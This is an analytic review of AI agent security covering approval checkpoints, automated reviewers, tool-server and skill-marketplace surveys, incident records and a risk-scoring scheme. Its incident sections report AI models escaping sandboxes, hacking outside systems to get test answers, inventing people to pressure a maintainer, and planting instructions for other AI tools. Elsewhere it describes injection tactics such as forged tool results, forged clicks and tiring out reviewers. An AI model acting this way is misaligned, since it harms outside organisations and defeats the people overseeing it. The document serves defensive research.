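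| Approver's refusal rate | Attacks stopped | Attack success rate with the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (TrustProbe's replay) | 56% | 2.2% |
| 60% (Yan, per-action approval) | 34% | 3.3% |
| 17% (Anthropic, early in a session) | 10% | 4.5% |
| 5% (Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts) | 3% | 4.9% |

The rows are illustrative because the factors come from different agents, people and threats. But they show that a checkpoint that more than halves the attack success rate with a perfect approver may barely reduce it with a tired one.

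Adding approval prompts can make the agent less secure. Suppose the owner requires approval for every action, which raises coverage from 69% to 100%, but the extra prompts lower the refusal rate from 17% to 5%. The share of attacks stopped then falls from 10% to 4% (0.82 × 0.05). At these refusal rates, requiring approval for every action would stop more attacks only if the original list of actions needing approval had covered less than 29% of attacks.

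*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) reports the same pattern in a simulation, where protection rises and then falls as more actions go to a reviewer who tires. The simulation used 125 coding-agent actions and language models as reviewers, and Turan says the next step is a study with real people. An attacker may also tire the reviewer on purpose by triggering many harmless approval requests before the harmful one.

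Yan's results suggest that a modest cut in prompts may not help much. Automated review reduced the number of prompts from 18 to 10, but people refused no more of the overreach they saw (54%, compared with 60% under per-action approval). Both prompt counts are small, though, compared with the hundreds a developer may face in a day.

Software practitioners describe a similar loss of attention. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, and people may well overstate how careful they are.

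In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% of practitioners said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, while 98% were more willing to grant read-only access. This is sensible for preventing accidents, but it leaves an opening for data theft, since file disclosure was the attack type that most often survived in TrustProbe's replay.

### Replacing the person with a model

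Claude Code's auto mode gives most approval decisions to a second model. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file reads and edits inside the project go ahead without review, and the second model reviews nearly everything else. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not what the agent has read or how the agent explains its actions, so text on a hostile web page can't reach it directly and a misled agent can't persuade it. A fast filter checks each action first, and the reviewer reasons at length only about those the filter flags. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over the decision.

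In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only six that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943.

The reviewer did less well on actions from real work. In earlier tests by Anthropic, it missed 17% of 52 actions where Claude had gone beyond a request, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overreach could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

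Prompt injection tests show more clearly what an automated checkpoint adds, though not for Claude. Trajectory Labs' attacks on Claude succeeded only 0.09% of the time with permissions bypassed and never in auto mode, so the reviewer had almost nothing to stop. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the coding agent Codex, was more vulnerable, with attacks succeeding 19.0% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Codex's automatic review, a reduction of 69%. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so an attacker who practised against Codex's reviewer might do better.

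Anthropic designed and sells auto mode, and Anthropic's own comparison of it with human approval supported making it the default. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan start in auto mode from release 2.1.283. The handbook adds that a project's own settings cannot turn on auto mode or the mode that bypasses permissions. Otherwise, anyone who got a developer to open a hostile project could switch off the developer's prompts. Anthropic still recommends that a person review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production systems.

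### Replacing judgement with a fixed rule

Some approvals need no judgement by a person or a model. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested payment agents with and without a program that checks each transfer against a written policy before it runs. The attacks came from a public contest with a $6,500 prize pool, in which people tried to talk a simulated bank's agent into paying someone it should not. Uchibeke replayed 4,371 of these attacks on 14 models. These are direct injections, because the attacker is the user.

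The main comparison used three policies that allowed payments to either one or three named recipients. Without the check, 140 of 76,842 runs paid someone the policy did not permit, compared with none of the 69,297 runs with the check. Among 68,970 pairs of runs matched on model, attack and form of replay, 105 runs without the check made such a payment and none with it did. The models requested payments about equally often in both conditions, and 25,370 runs with the check still made a permitted payment, so the check was not blocking all payments.

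The count of zero failures with the check is nearly true by definition, because the same policy decided both what the check blocked and what counted as a failure. The result does show that the check ran whenever it was needed and that no attacker argued a way past it. In one group of attacks, the attacker pasted in a forged tool result to make it appear that the bank had already verified the recipient. These attacks produced 112 of the 140 failures that occurred without the check. A reviewer who read the conversation might have believed the forgery too, but the program checked only where the money was going.

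The tens of thousands of runs are weaker evidence than they appear. The 140 failures came from 24 of 790 contest sessions, and one session produced 67 of them. Treating each session as one independent trial, Uchibeke puts the upper limit on the failure rate with the check in place at 0.38%. Five of the 14 models made no forbidden payment without the check.

Checking the recipient against a list also doesn't show whether a permitted payment is legitimate. Under the policy with the most conditions, models requested a payment in 79% of runs, almost always to the approved recipient, and Uchibeke did not judge whether those payments were legitimate. The duplicate refund that Liu and colleagues obtained would pass this check. Uchibeke tested no ordinary customers, so the results don't show how many legitimate payments the policy would block. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check,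 but has released the data and scoring code.

### Asking less often or asking every time

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that people must keep the final say. They reviewed 59 papers, 21 production systems and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. All 21 systems relied on people in some way, and 15 asked for approval while the agent worked. None used the method that Wang, Li and Tian call intent anchoring, in which software infers what the user wants and checks each action against it.

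Their best argument is that even a more capable reviewing model would lack information the user never gave. If a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", no reviewing model can determine for certain whether that includes the copies on a shared server. They also argue that whatever misleads the agent may mislead the model that guards it. Auto mode reduces this second problem by hiding hostile text from the reviewer, but it doesn't supply the missing information.

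Wang, Li and Tian describe approval during a task as giving strong protection but demanding a lot of attention. Anthropic's experiment undercuts the claim of strong protection, since a person who approves 86% of dangerous commands provides little. Wang, Li and Tian's own proposals are compatible with this result, as they favour asking for approval only when an action is risky. They report that one research system built this way prevented every targeted attack in its tests while losing 2% of its usefulness.

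There is still a good case for asking every time when an agent does little. For a mail assistant that sends five messages a day, this adds little work for the user. Per-action approval blocked the most overreach in Yan's study and took only 22 seconds longer than automated review over the whole simulated day. It also covers actions that nobody thought to list, and gaps in coverage caused most of the survivals in TrustProbe's replay. Of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues, 22% refuse blanket permission and prefer a separate request each time.

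For a coding agent that runs hundreds of commands, the evidence supports fewer human checkpoints, backed by software-enforced rules and automated review. Asking a person to approve each command separately can also hide the danger. In Turan's example, an agent reads a secret, writes a public file and then publishes it, and each step may look harmless alone.

Users may pay more attention when approving a whole plan than when approving individual actions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, though they may reject many plans for being poor solutions rather than unsafe. Plan approval is a weak defence against indirect injection, because it happens before the agent has read the hostile text.

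Owners can test whether their human checkpoints work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the person overseeing it catches them. For a mail assistant, the owner's security team could occasionally insert a request to send a confidential file to an unknown address, and make sure approving it sends nothing. Someone who refuses 3 of 20 planted requests has a refusal rate of 15%, but with so few trials the true rate could be from about 3% to 38%.

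## Surveys of deployed agents and tool servers

The experiments used configurations that their designers chose, so the results matter to agent owners only if real agents are configured similarly. For example, a steep rise in risk between 40 and 50 tools would matter little if most agents had ten. Nobody keeps a register of running agents, so researchers study published code, servers reachable on the open internet, download counts and AI companies' logs.

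### What tool servers can do

Stein (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers for *How are AI agents used?* A language model sorted the tools into those that read data, those that analyse it, and "action" tools that change something outside the agent. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

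General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser or run arbitrary code, made up 14% of published tools but 45% of downloads over the whole period. A count of published tools therefore understates how often people install the powerful ones. A browser tool also exposes an agent both by bringing in text that strangers wrote and by letting the agent act on it.

Downloads are only a rough guide to use. Stein had download figures for 3,854 of the servers and counted each download as one use of every tool on the server. This method counts the same server again when it is installed on a new virtual machine and misses the ready-made connectors in chatbots.

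A researcher at Rapid7, which sells security products, searched for code that imports MCP development kits, discarded projects that did not start, and read the tool definitions in the rest. The servers offered familiar functions such as file access, web requests and database queries. Arbitrary code execution was the least common, but Rapid7's summary gives no sample size or percentages, so its frequency is unknown. Rapid7 rates most servers as low-risk individually and considers combinations more dangerous, such as a tool that fetches web pages alongside one that writes files.

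Other servers accept connections from anyone on the internet. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 of these services on 28 April 2026 and over 21,000 by 6 May. Censys, which sells internet-scan data, had started looking only on 24 April, so much of the rise may come from its scanner finding services that were already online. It asked each service for a list of what it offered but didn't run anything. The average service listed 6.5 tools, data sources and prompt templates. About 90 services had a tool with a name like run_command. Names can mislead, though. Censys thinks one server that appeared to expose many of a company's API keys was probably a decoy for attackers or a test system.

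### Flaws in the servers' code

In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses in 222 MCP server projects on GitHub. They chose Python projects that had more than 100 stars (users' bookmarks) and had been updated since January 2025. They ran two code-analysis programs on the projects and a third on some of them. The programs found at least one weakness in 191 projects (86%).

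Kumar and colleagues sorted the weaknesses into four groups and measured how often they occurred together. The groups are protocol weaknesses, such as missing access checks; tool weaknesses, such as flaws that let an attacker insert commands; resource weaknesses, which expose data; and prompt weaknesses, which involve badly checked inputs.

| Projects with this weakness | Also had a protocol weakness | Also had a resource weakness | Also had a tool weakness |
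|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 87% | 84% | – |
| Resource | 88% | – | not stated |
| Prompt | 94% | 94% | 78% |

Kumar and colleagues interpret these overlaps as attack chains, in which a missing access check lets an attacker reach a flawed tool and then steal data through it. But missing authorization, one of the protocol weaknesses, appeared in 154 of the 191 flagged projects (81%). Protocol weaknesses were therefore common among flagged projects in general, so the 87% overlap is weak evidence of a special link with tool weaknesses. Project size could also explain some of the overlap, since larger projects have more room for flaws of every kind.

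*Hunt Them All*, by Oliveira and Fiser of the security vendor Trend Micro, covered far more code and found a much lower rate. An AI agent read over 19,000 open-source MCP server repositories and flagged 17,558 possible vulnerabilities, which a second pass reduced to just over 15,000. Another agent checked a random sample of 2,287 of these and kept 438. Oliveira and Fiser reviewed those by hand and confirmed that 93 were exploitable, or 4.1% of the sample. The most common types were SQL injection, remote code execution and access to files outside the intended folder.

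The 4.1% is a share of flagged vulnerabilities. Applied to the 15,000 flagged, it gives about 610 real vulnerabilities, in at most 610 of the 19,000 repositories (3%). The true number could be higher, because nobody reviewed the 1,849 candidates that the last agent rejected. Oliveira and Fiser estimate that about 770 repositories are exploitable, but they get this figure by applying the 4.1% to all 19,000 repositories.

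Much of the gap between 86% and 3% comes from what each team counted. Missing or faulty authentication and authorization account for 53% of Kumar and colleagues' findings. Oliveira and Fiser deliberately excluded missing authentication because most MCP servers don't have authentication. Kumar and colleagues also counted everything their programs flagged, while Oliveira and Fiser counted only findings that passed a manual review.

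Flags from automated scanners can be nearly useless for comparing servers. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) collected 64,611 servers and got more than 37,000 of them running. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, but fewer than half of the alerts the researchers checked by hand were correct, and the scanners often disagreed with each other.

Tests of live servers avoid some of these problems. Padilla, an independent researcher, tested 414 internet-facing servers in July 2026 and reported 68 vulnerabilities (*Exposed by Design*, 2026). Of these servers, 91.8% did not use OAuth, a standard way of granting access, though some of those used fixed tokens or keys instead. In one scan, Padilla confirmed 464 servers, 106 of which let anyone call their tools without a credential. Three days later, 193 of the 464 had disappeared, so a list of live servers goes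 out of date quickly. Internet scans also miss servers that run on the user's own computer.

### Which servers people connect together

A server that reads public web pages poses a different risk when paired with a company's payment system than with a weather service. Pynt's curve appears to assume that people choose servers at random. Data from *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) could replace this assumption. They searched public code repositories for the configuration files that specify which servers an agent connects to, and extracted 9,200 entries. They leave the question of which servers appear together to future work, but a researcher could use the entries to calculate how often projects list a source of untrusted input alongside a sensitive action.

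The answer would still be approximate. Only 5,975 of the entries matched a known server, and nobody has yet measured how accurate the matches are. An entry also doesn't show that anyone ran the server. A developer's private settings may add a mail or chat server that isn't listed in the project's public files.

### Skills in public marketplaces

*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that one skill marketplace grew from 15,082 skills in December 2025 to 73,193 a month later. Estimates of how many skills are dangerous differ by a factor of more than 400. The highest comes from an audit cited in *SkillProbe* (2026), and the two lowest from *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) and *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026).

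| Source | Skills examined | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit cited in *SkillProbe* | 31,132 | At least one vulnerability | 26.1% |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | A scanner's verdict of malicious or suspicious | 5.4% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | Malicious behaviour confirmed by running the skill | 0.16% |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 | A hidden malicious payload in a skill that looks legitimate | 0.06% |

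The first row mostly concerns flaws, which an honest author can introduce by accident. About a third of the skills with threat signals in Pandey and colleagues' survey were tools for offensive security, which may be legitimate. The 0.16% figure is probably too low, because the researchers ran only 4,287 skills that had already looked suspicious. One attacker was behind 54.1% of the malicious activity they found, and the marketplaces removed all 157 confirmed skills after the researchers reported them. The rate at any moment can therefore depend heavily on one attacker and on how quickly marketplaces respond.

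A harmless skill can still give a hijacked agent more capabilities. Pandey and colleagues had a language model read each skill's files and infer what it could do. Half of the skills could run shell commands, and 628 (10%) had all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. Four in five of the skills with the two highest exposure ratings had no threat verdict, so a marketplace that screens only for malice would let them through.

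Users would struggle to see this before installing a skill. Only 770 of the 6,061 skills with readable headers listed any pre-approved tools, and 59% of those lists understated what the skill could do. When the researchers ran skills in an isolated environment, they recorded shell use in only 8% of them. One short run executes little of a skill's code, so the share that would use a shell in practice is probably between 8% and 50%.

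Three of the five authors work for Metano Labs, which built the scanner, and no outsider has evaluated it. The authors also left out the most and least popular skills, so the shares do not describe whole marketplaces. *SkillProbe* points out that the earlier large surveys did not study attacks that combine several skills, a gap that also exists for servers.

### How long agents run and who checks them

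The best data on autonomy come from Anthropic, which analysed its own customers' use of Claude in late 2025 and early 2026. In Claude Code, the median turn, from when the agent starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, then fell somewhat. Turn length in seconds doesn't convert neatly into a number of tool calls, so these figures can't be compared directly with those from experiments on chain length.

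People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Stepping in does not give the same security as approving each step, because an interruption may come after the data has already left the system.

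The approval figures are also out of date. When Anthropic collected them, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, but new sessions now start in auto mode. Exposure has probably also grown because people use the tool heavily. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic put average use at 20 hours a week.

Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies build on Claude. Claude classified each call from its context, detecting some human involvement in 73% of calls and rating 0.8% as irreversible, such as an email to a customer. The 73% is an upper estimate of the involvement visible to Anthropic, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. But Anthropic's customers may also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

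If the 0.8% rate of irreversible actions applied independently to each call, a task with 25 calls would have an 18% chance of including at least one, and a task with 100 calls would have a 55% chance. These actions probably cluster in certain agents, such as those that write to customers, so many tasks would have none and some would have several.

Humans were also involved in a smaller share of calls on harder tasks, 67% on the most complex compared with 87% on the simplest. Experiments usually vary chain length and checkpoints separately, but in practice the agents with the longest tasks may also have the fewest checkpoints.

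Other companies have published little that is comparable. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. This suggests that agents are given less autonomy than Claude Code's longest turns indicate, but the survey relies on self-reports.

### Which settings researchers can observe

| Setting | Observable at scale | Largely unobserved |
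|---|---|---|
| Model | Each provider's own traffic | Which models run with which tools across the market |
| Tools | Published tools, downloads and public configuration files | The full set connected to a running agent |
| Permissions | What a skill's author declares, often inaccurately | The accounts, files and credentials an agent can reach |
| Input sources | Which published tools read outside content | Who can write to the content a particular agent reads |
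| Step limit | Turn length in Claude Code, and survey answers | The limits that owners set in most other products |
| Checkpoints | Approval settings and interruptions in Claude Code | Whether approvers read what they approve, and any later review |

The missing column matters most when one setting changes the effect of another. In the experiments, an attack's success depended on whether the agent could take a particular harmful action while a stranger's text was in its context. Estimating how many deployed agents are in that position requires knowing each agent's combination of tools, permissions and input sources. Public code shows some of the tools but not the permissions. Anthropic sees the tool calls but can't reliably link its API customers' separate requests into sessions, so it can't tell whether the agent that read a stranger's message is the same one that later sent a file.

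## Recorded incidents

When an agent does harm, an investigation may reveal the combination of tools, permissions and inputs involved, which surveys of deployed agents miss. Incident reports could therefore help check the experimental results, but people often count three different things as incidents. In an attack, an outsider uses someone's agent to cause harm. In a demonstration, researchers show that such an attack would work on a live product. In the third kind, there is no attacker, and an agent does something harmful while pursuing a goal its own operator set. Only attacks and demonstrations are direct evidence of how exploitable agents are.

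*AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) describes five cases in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached outside systems during tests, and ten test runs at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which agents took unauthorised actions. The "10 Orgs" in the title probably comes from the ten test runs, not from a count of organisations. The article also lists indirect prompt injection among the main causes, although the agents were working on tasks their own testers had set.

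### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. In June, an engineer on Binance's wallet development team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer worked with. In September they approached a second engineer with a fake job offer and a coding test that contained malware.

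On 20 October, the attackers used the second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of systems belonging to two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transactions. They emptied five wallets of 233 million XRP within four minutes, then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies.

Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, emphasises that the first engineer was trying to install an AI coding tool. The engineer clicked a malicious advertisement and got a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software. The attempt to install an AI tool is a weak reason to blame AI, since an advertisement for any popular developer tool could have worked the same way.

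In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the new element in the Binance hack was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. The other steps relied on a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software, and "none of it required a model". Segal calls the hack the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools. Cybore sells a product that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, but this argument does little to promote it.

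Neither Segal nor Constantin says how the attackers used the AI tool, so it is unclear how exploitable the tool was. If they hid instructions in something the tool read, this was an indirect prompt injection. If they typed requests from the engineer's computer, the tool followed requests that appeared to come from an authorized user. Training the model to resist injections would not have helped in that case, but narrower permissions might have.

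The $6.3 billion is also a poor measure of the harm that the AI tool made possible, because the attackers already controlled one engineer's computer and might have reached the two developers some other way.

The case also shows how easily an AI tool's role can go unrecorded. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, attributed it to an engineer's compromised laptop and did not mention an AI tool. Anyone classifying the theft that day would have called it an ordinary intrusion. Only the fuller report of 3 November mentioned the tool, and many companies never publish a second report.

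### Demonstrations on live products

Four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways over about ten days in July 2026, according to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026). One attack poisoned an agent's memory. Another, by the company Manifold Security, targeted Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's assistant for the Chrome browser.

Claude for Chrome has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks. The software did not check whether a click came from a person, so any other extension in the browser could forge one with six lines of code. Manifold used forged clicks to make Claude read a user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. An attacker would first need to get a malicious extension into the user's browser.

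In this attack, the software around the model accepts a false signal that the user has asked for something, and the model then acts on the request as it normally would. The attack doesn't rely on hostile text to manipulate the model, so benchmarks that plant instructions in emails and web pages would miss the flaw, however many attacks they included.

Manifold rated the flaw as high severity by default and critical when the user had turned on "Act without asking", because Claude then reads the data silently. Claude has the same tools in both settings, but by default it has to ask the user first. The ratings are judgements of severity, not measured success rates. How much the approval step reduces the risk in practice depends on how many users would notice and refuse the request. In Anthropic's experiment with professional testers, few refused even plainly dangerous commands.

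Demonstrations show that an attack is possible. Their number is a better measure of how many researchers are looking for attacks than of how easy agents are to exploit. Researchers also seldom publish how many attempts failed. Four demonstrations in ten days could mean that agents had become easier to exploit, or that four projects finished at about the same time.

### Harm without an attacker

Most of the widely reported agent incidents of summer 2026 involved no attacker. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists several. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had exploited an unknown vulnerability to leave their sandbox, an isolated test environment. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to a test. On 5 August, Meta said that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached another company's systems during a security test. Days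 later, news emerged that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had used an unintended internet connection to look up answers on GitHub.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models compromised the systems of three organisations during "capture-the-flag" exercises, a common type of hacking test. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that helped run the tests, had left the test environment connected to the internet.

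The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet* describes models that acted on real systems although their instructions described a simulation with no internet access. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, and an internal research model also attacked outside systems.

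The testers had asked the models to hack, but the models attacked the wrong targets. No outsider had written anything to steer them, so even a perfect defence against prompt injection would have made no difference. The cases are more useful for judging severity, because they show how much damage a capable agent can do with an open network connection and nothing to block its actions. An attacker who took control of such an agent would have the same means.

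Most incident reports don't say how many runs went well, but AISI's *Incident Report* does. AISI was comparing two simulated networks that test whether an agent can carry out a cyberattack. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, with internet access on and the developers' filters against cyber misuse off. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions, and the other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves nine affected runs for Mythos 5:

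| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The 21% overstates how often Mythos 5 would start behaving this way, because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a sustained effort by one agent. Some runs also had a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the permitted scope. But agents went out of scope even in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

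In the most serious incident, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that several cases came close to causing it and that human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, prevented it.

The agent also planted instructions where it expected other people's AI coding tools to read them. If one of those tools had followed the instructions, its owner would have suffered an indirect prompt injection with no human attacker involved. The incident would then count as an attack for the tool's owner and as harm without an attacker for AISI.

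AISI says it is adding monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a test. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar system that Anthropic has built, a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it finds either, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

### Seven cases compared

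| Case | Untrusted input | Sensitive action | Number of steps | Checkpoint | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack:** Binance, October 2026 | Unclear; attackers controlled an engineer's computer | Helping attackers take over two developers' systems | Unknown for the AI tool | Unknown | About $6.3 billion stolen |
| **Demonstration:** EchoLeak, 2025 | One email | Sending data out through an image | One answer from the assistant | Absent | Microsoft patched it; no evidence of malicious use |
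| **Demonstration:** code execution through Gmail, 2025 | One email | Running code through a second MCP server | At least two tool calls | Unknown | Worked after several failures |
| **Demonstration:** Claude for Chrome, July 2026 | A forged click | Reading mail, documents and a calendar | One built-in task | Present by default, absent in "Act without asking" | Researchers could read private data |
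| **No attacker:** OpenAI's models, disclosed July 2026 | None known | Breaking into Hugging Face | Unknown | Unknown; the models escaped a sandbox | Unauthorized access |
| **No attacker:** Anthropic's models, disclosed July 2026 | None known | Attacking outside systems | Unknown | Unknown; the network was open by mistake | Three organisations' systems compromised |
| **No attacker:** AISI's tests, July 2026 | None known | Submitting malicious code and deceiving its maintainer | Many, over a sustained effort | Absent on AISI's side; the maintainer reviewed the code | Maintainer refused; no known real-world harm |

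The demonstrations have the most complete entries because the researchers wanted to explain how the attacks worked. The entry for the one harmful attack is the least complete. Binance's account describes five months of preparation in some detail but omits the number of steps the AI tool took, which would be needed to plot risk against chain length.

The checkpoint column is also misleading. When a checkpoint works, there is usually no incident to report, so a collection of failures will contain few working checkpoints even if most agents have them. None of the seven cases has a checkpoint on the owner's side that is known to have stopped the agent, but this does not show that missing checkpoints cause incidents. The maintainer's refusal is on record only because AISI published an attempt that failed.

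Larger collections have the same problem. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws heavily on press reports, covers AI systems of every kind. A researcher could pick out the cases involving agents and add columns for tools, chain length and checkpoints, but many of the cells would be empty, as they are here.

### Why counts do not give a rate

An incident rate needs a denominator, such as the number of agents running or the hours they ran. Nobody has this for agents in general, and even a single company's rate can vary greatly depending on which runs it counts. Anthropic found its first three incidents by reviewing about 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests, or one per 47,000 runs. After a much wider search, the total was four incidents in 481 million transcripts, or one per 120 million. The second rate is lower by a factor of more than 2,500, mainly because the search included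 so many more transcripts.

The incident count is uncertain too. Opus 4.7's four runs against one company's website count as one incident, but AISI would have counted four affected runs. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic's initial review missed it because its transcripts were in a separate batch. Anthropic found that batch in August while gathering material for METR, an independent group investigating the incidents.

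Disclosures also cluster in time. Anthropic found its incidents in a review it began after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face case. A graph of incidents by disclosure date would show a burst in July and August 2026, even though one of Anthropic's cases had gone undetected for months. If agents caused 100 incidents every year, but companies disclosed 10% of them one year and 30% the next, the public count would triple from 10 to 30.

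Growing use can make incidents more frequent even as each agent becomes safer. In this invented example, companies disclose every incident:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents running | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| Hours each agent runs | 500 | 1,000 |
| Incidents | 20 | 60 |
| Damage per incident | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Total damage | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| Risk per agent | $2 | $1 |
| Incidents per million hours of running | 0.4 | 0.1 |

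Incidents and total damage triple, but the risk per agent halves and incidents per running hour fall by 75%. A vendor could therefore accurately advertise a 75% improvement even though a newspaper could accurately report that incidents had tripled.

Neither figure shows whether agents became harder to exploit. Risk per agent would also halve if attackers made half as many attempts on each agent with the same success rate. Telling these explanations apart requires a count of all attempts, including failed ones. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for injecting instructions into agents, which makes more attempts likely but doesn't measure them. Researchers could measure the trend by searching the same sample of mailboxes and web pages for injections every month.

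Binance says it stopped 57 suspected threats linked to North Korea in 2026, which gives a partial count of attempts. The FBI attributes the theft to a North Korean group, and North Korea denies this. Counting the theft as one success in 58 attempts gives a success rate of 1.7%, but with only one success, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.04% to 9%. A "threat" may also be anything from one suspicious email to a months-long operation, and there is no reason to think most of the 57 involved an AI tool.

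Attackers choose their targets, so an agent's incident count depends on how often it is attacked as well as how easily it is exploited. Suppose a bank's agent faces 10,000 attacks a year and 0.1% succeed, while a chess club's agent faces 20 and 5% succeed. The bank has ten incidents a year and the club has one, even though each attack on the bank's agent is only a fiftieth as likely to succeed. If banks also give their agents more tools than chess clubs do, the data will show a link between tools and incidents even if extra tools don't make an agent easier to exploit.

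Researchers could borrow the case-control method from medicine and compare exploited agents with similar unexploited ones, which wouldn't require counting every agent. If 80% of the exploited agents and 40% of the others had run without a checkpoint, the odds of exploitation would be six times as high for agents without one. The two groups would need to match in the value of what they protect, how many hours they run and which tools they have. The researchers would also need each exploited agent's full configuration, which Binance, for example, has not made public for its AI tool.

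## Scores that turn a deployment's configuration into a risk number

Incident records rarely give an agent's full configuration, and few owners can afford to run their own attack tests. A scoring scheme needs neither incident records nor attack tests. An assessor grades how the agent is set up, and a formula turns the grades into a number. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, set out one such scheme in *AIVSS Scoring System For OWASP Agentic AI Core Security Risks v0.8* (2026). Huang, the project's leader, announced it on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026).

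### The severity score underneath

AIVSS starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the security industry's standard ten-point scale for the severity of a software flaw. An assessor answers a fixed set of questions about the attack, such as whether it works over a network, how complex it is and what privileges it requires. The assessor also rates the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, both in the flawed system and in systems connected to it. According to OWASP's version 0.5 of AIVSS, experts sorted the possible combinations of answers into groups and gave each group a score. A calculator looks up the group's score and subtracts a little if the flaw is milder than the worst in that group.

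In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker easily gets an internet-facing agent to run code and infect the systems behind it. That flaw scores 9.4. In another, an attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goals until it gives inaccurate answers. This is harder to do and less damaging, and it scores 2.1. Scores below 4.0 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or above critical.

### The AIVSS formula

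AIVSS adds an uplift for the agent's configuration. The assessor gives each of ten factors 0, 0.5 or 1 and adds them up:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

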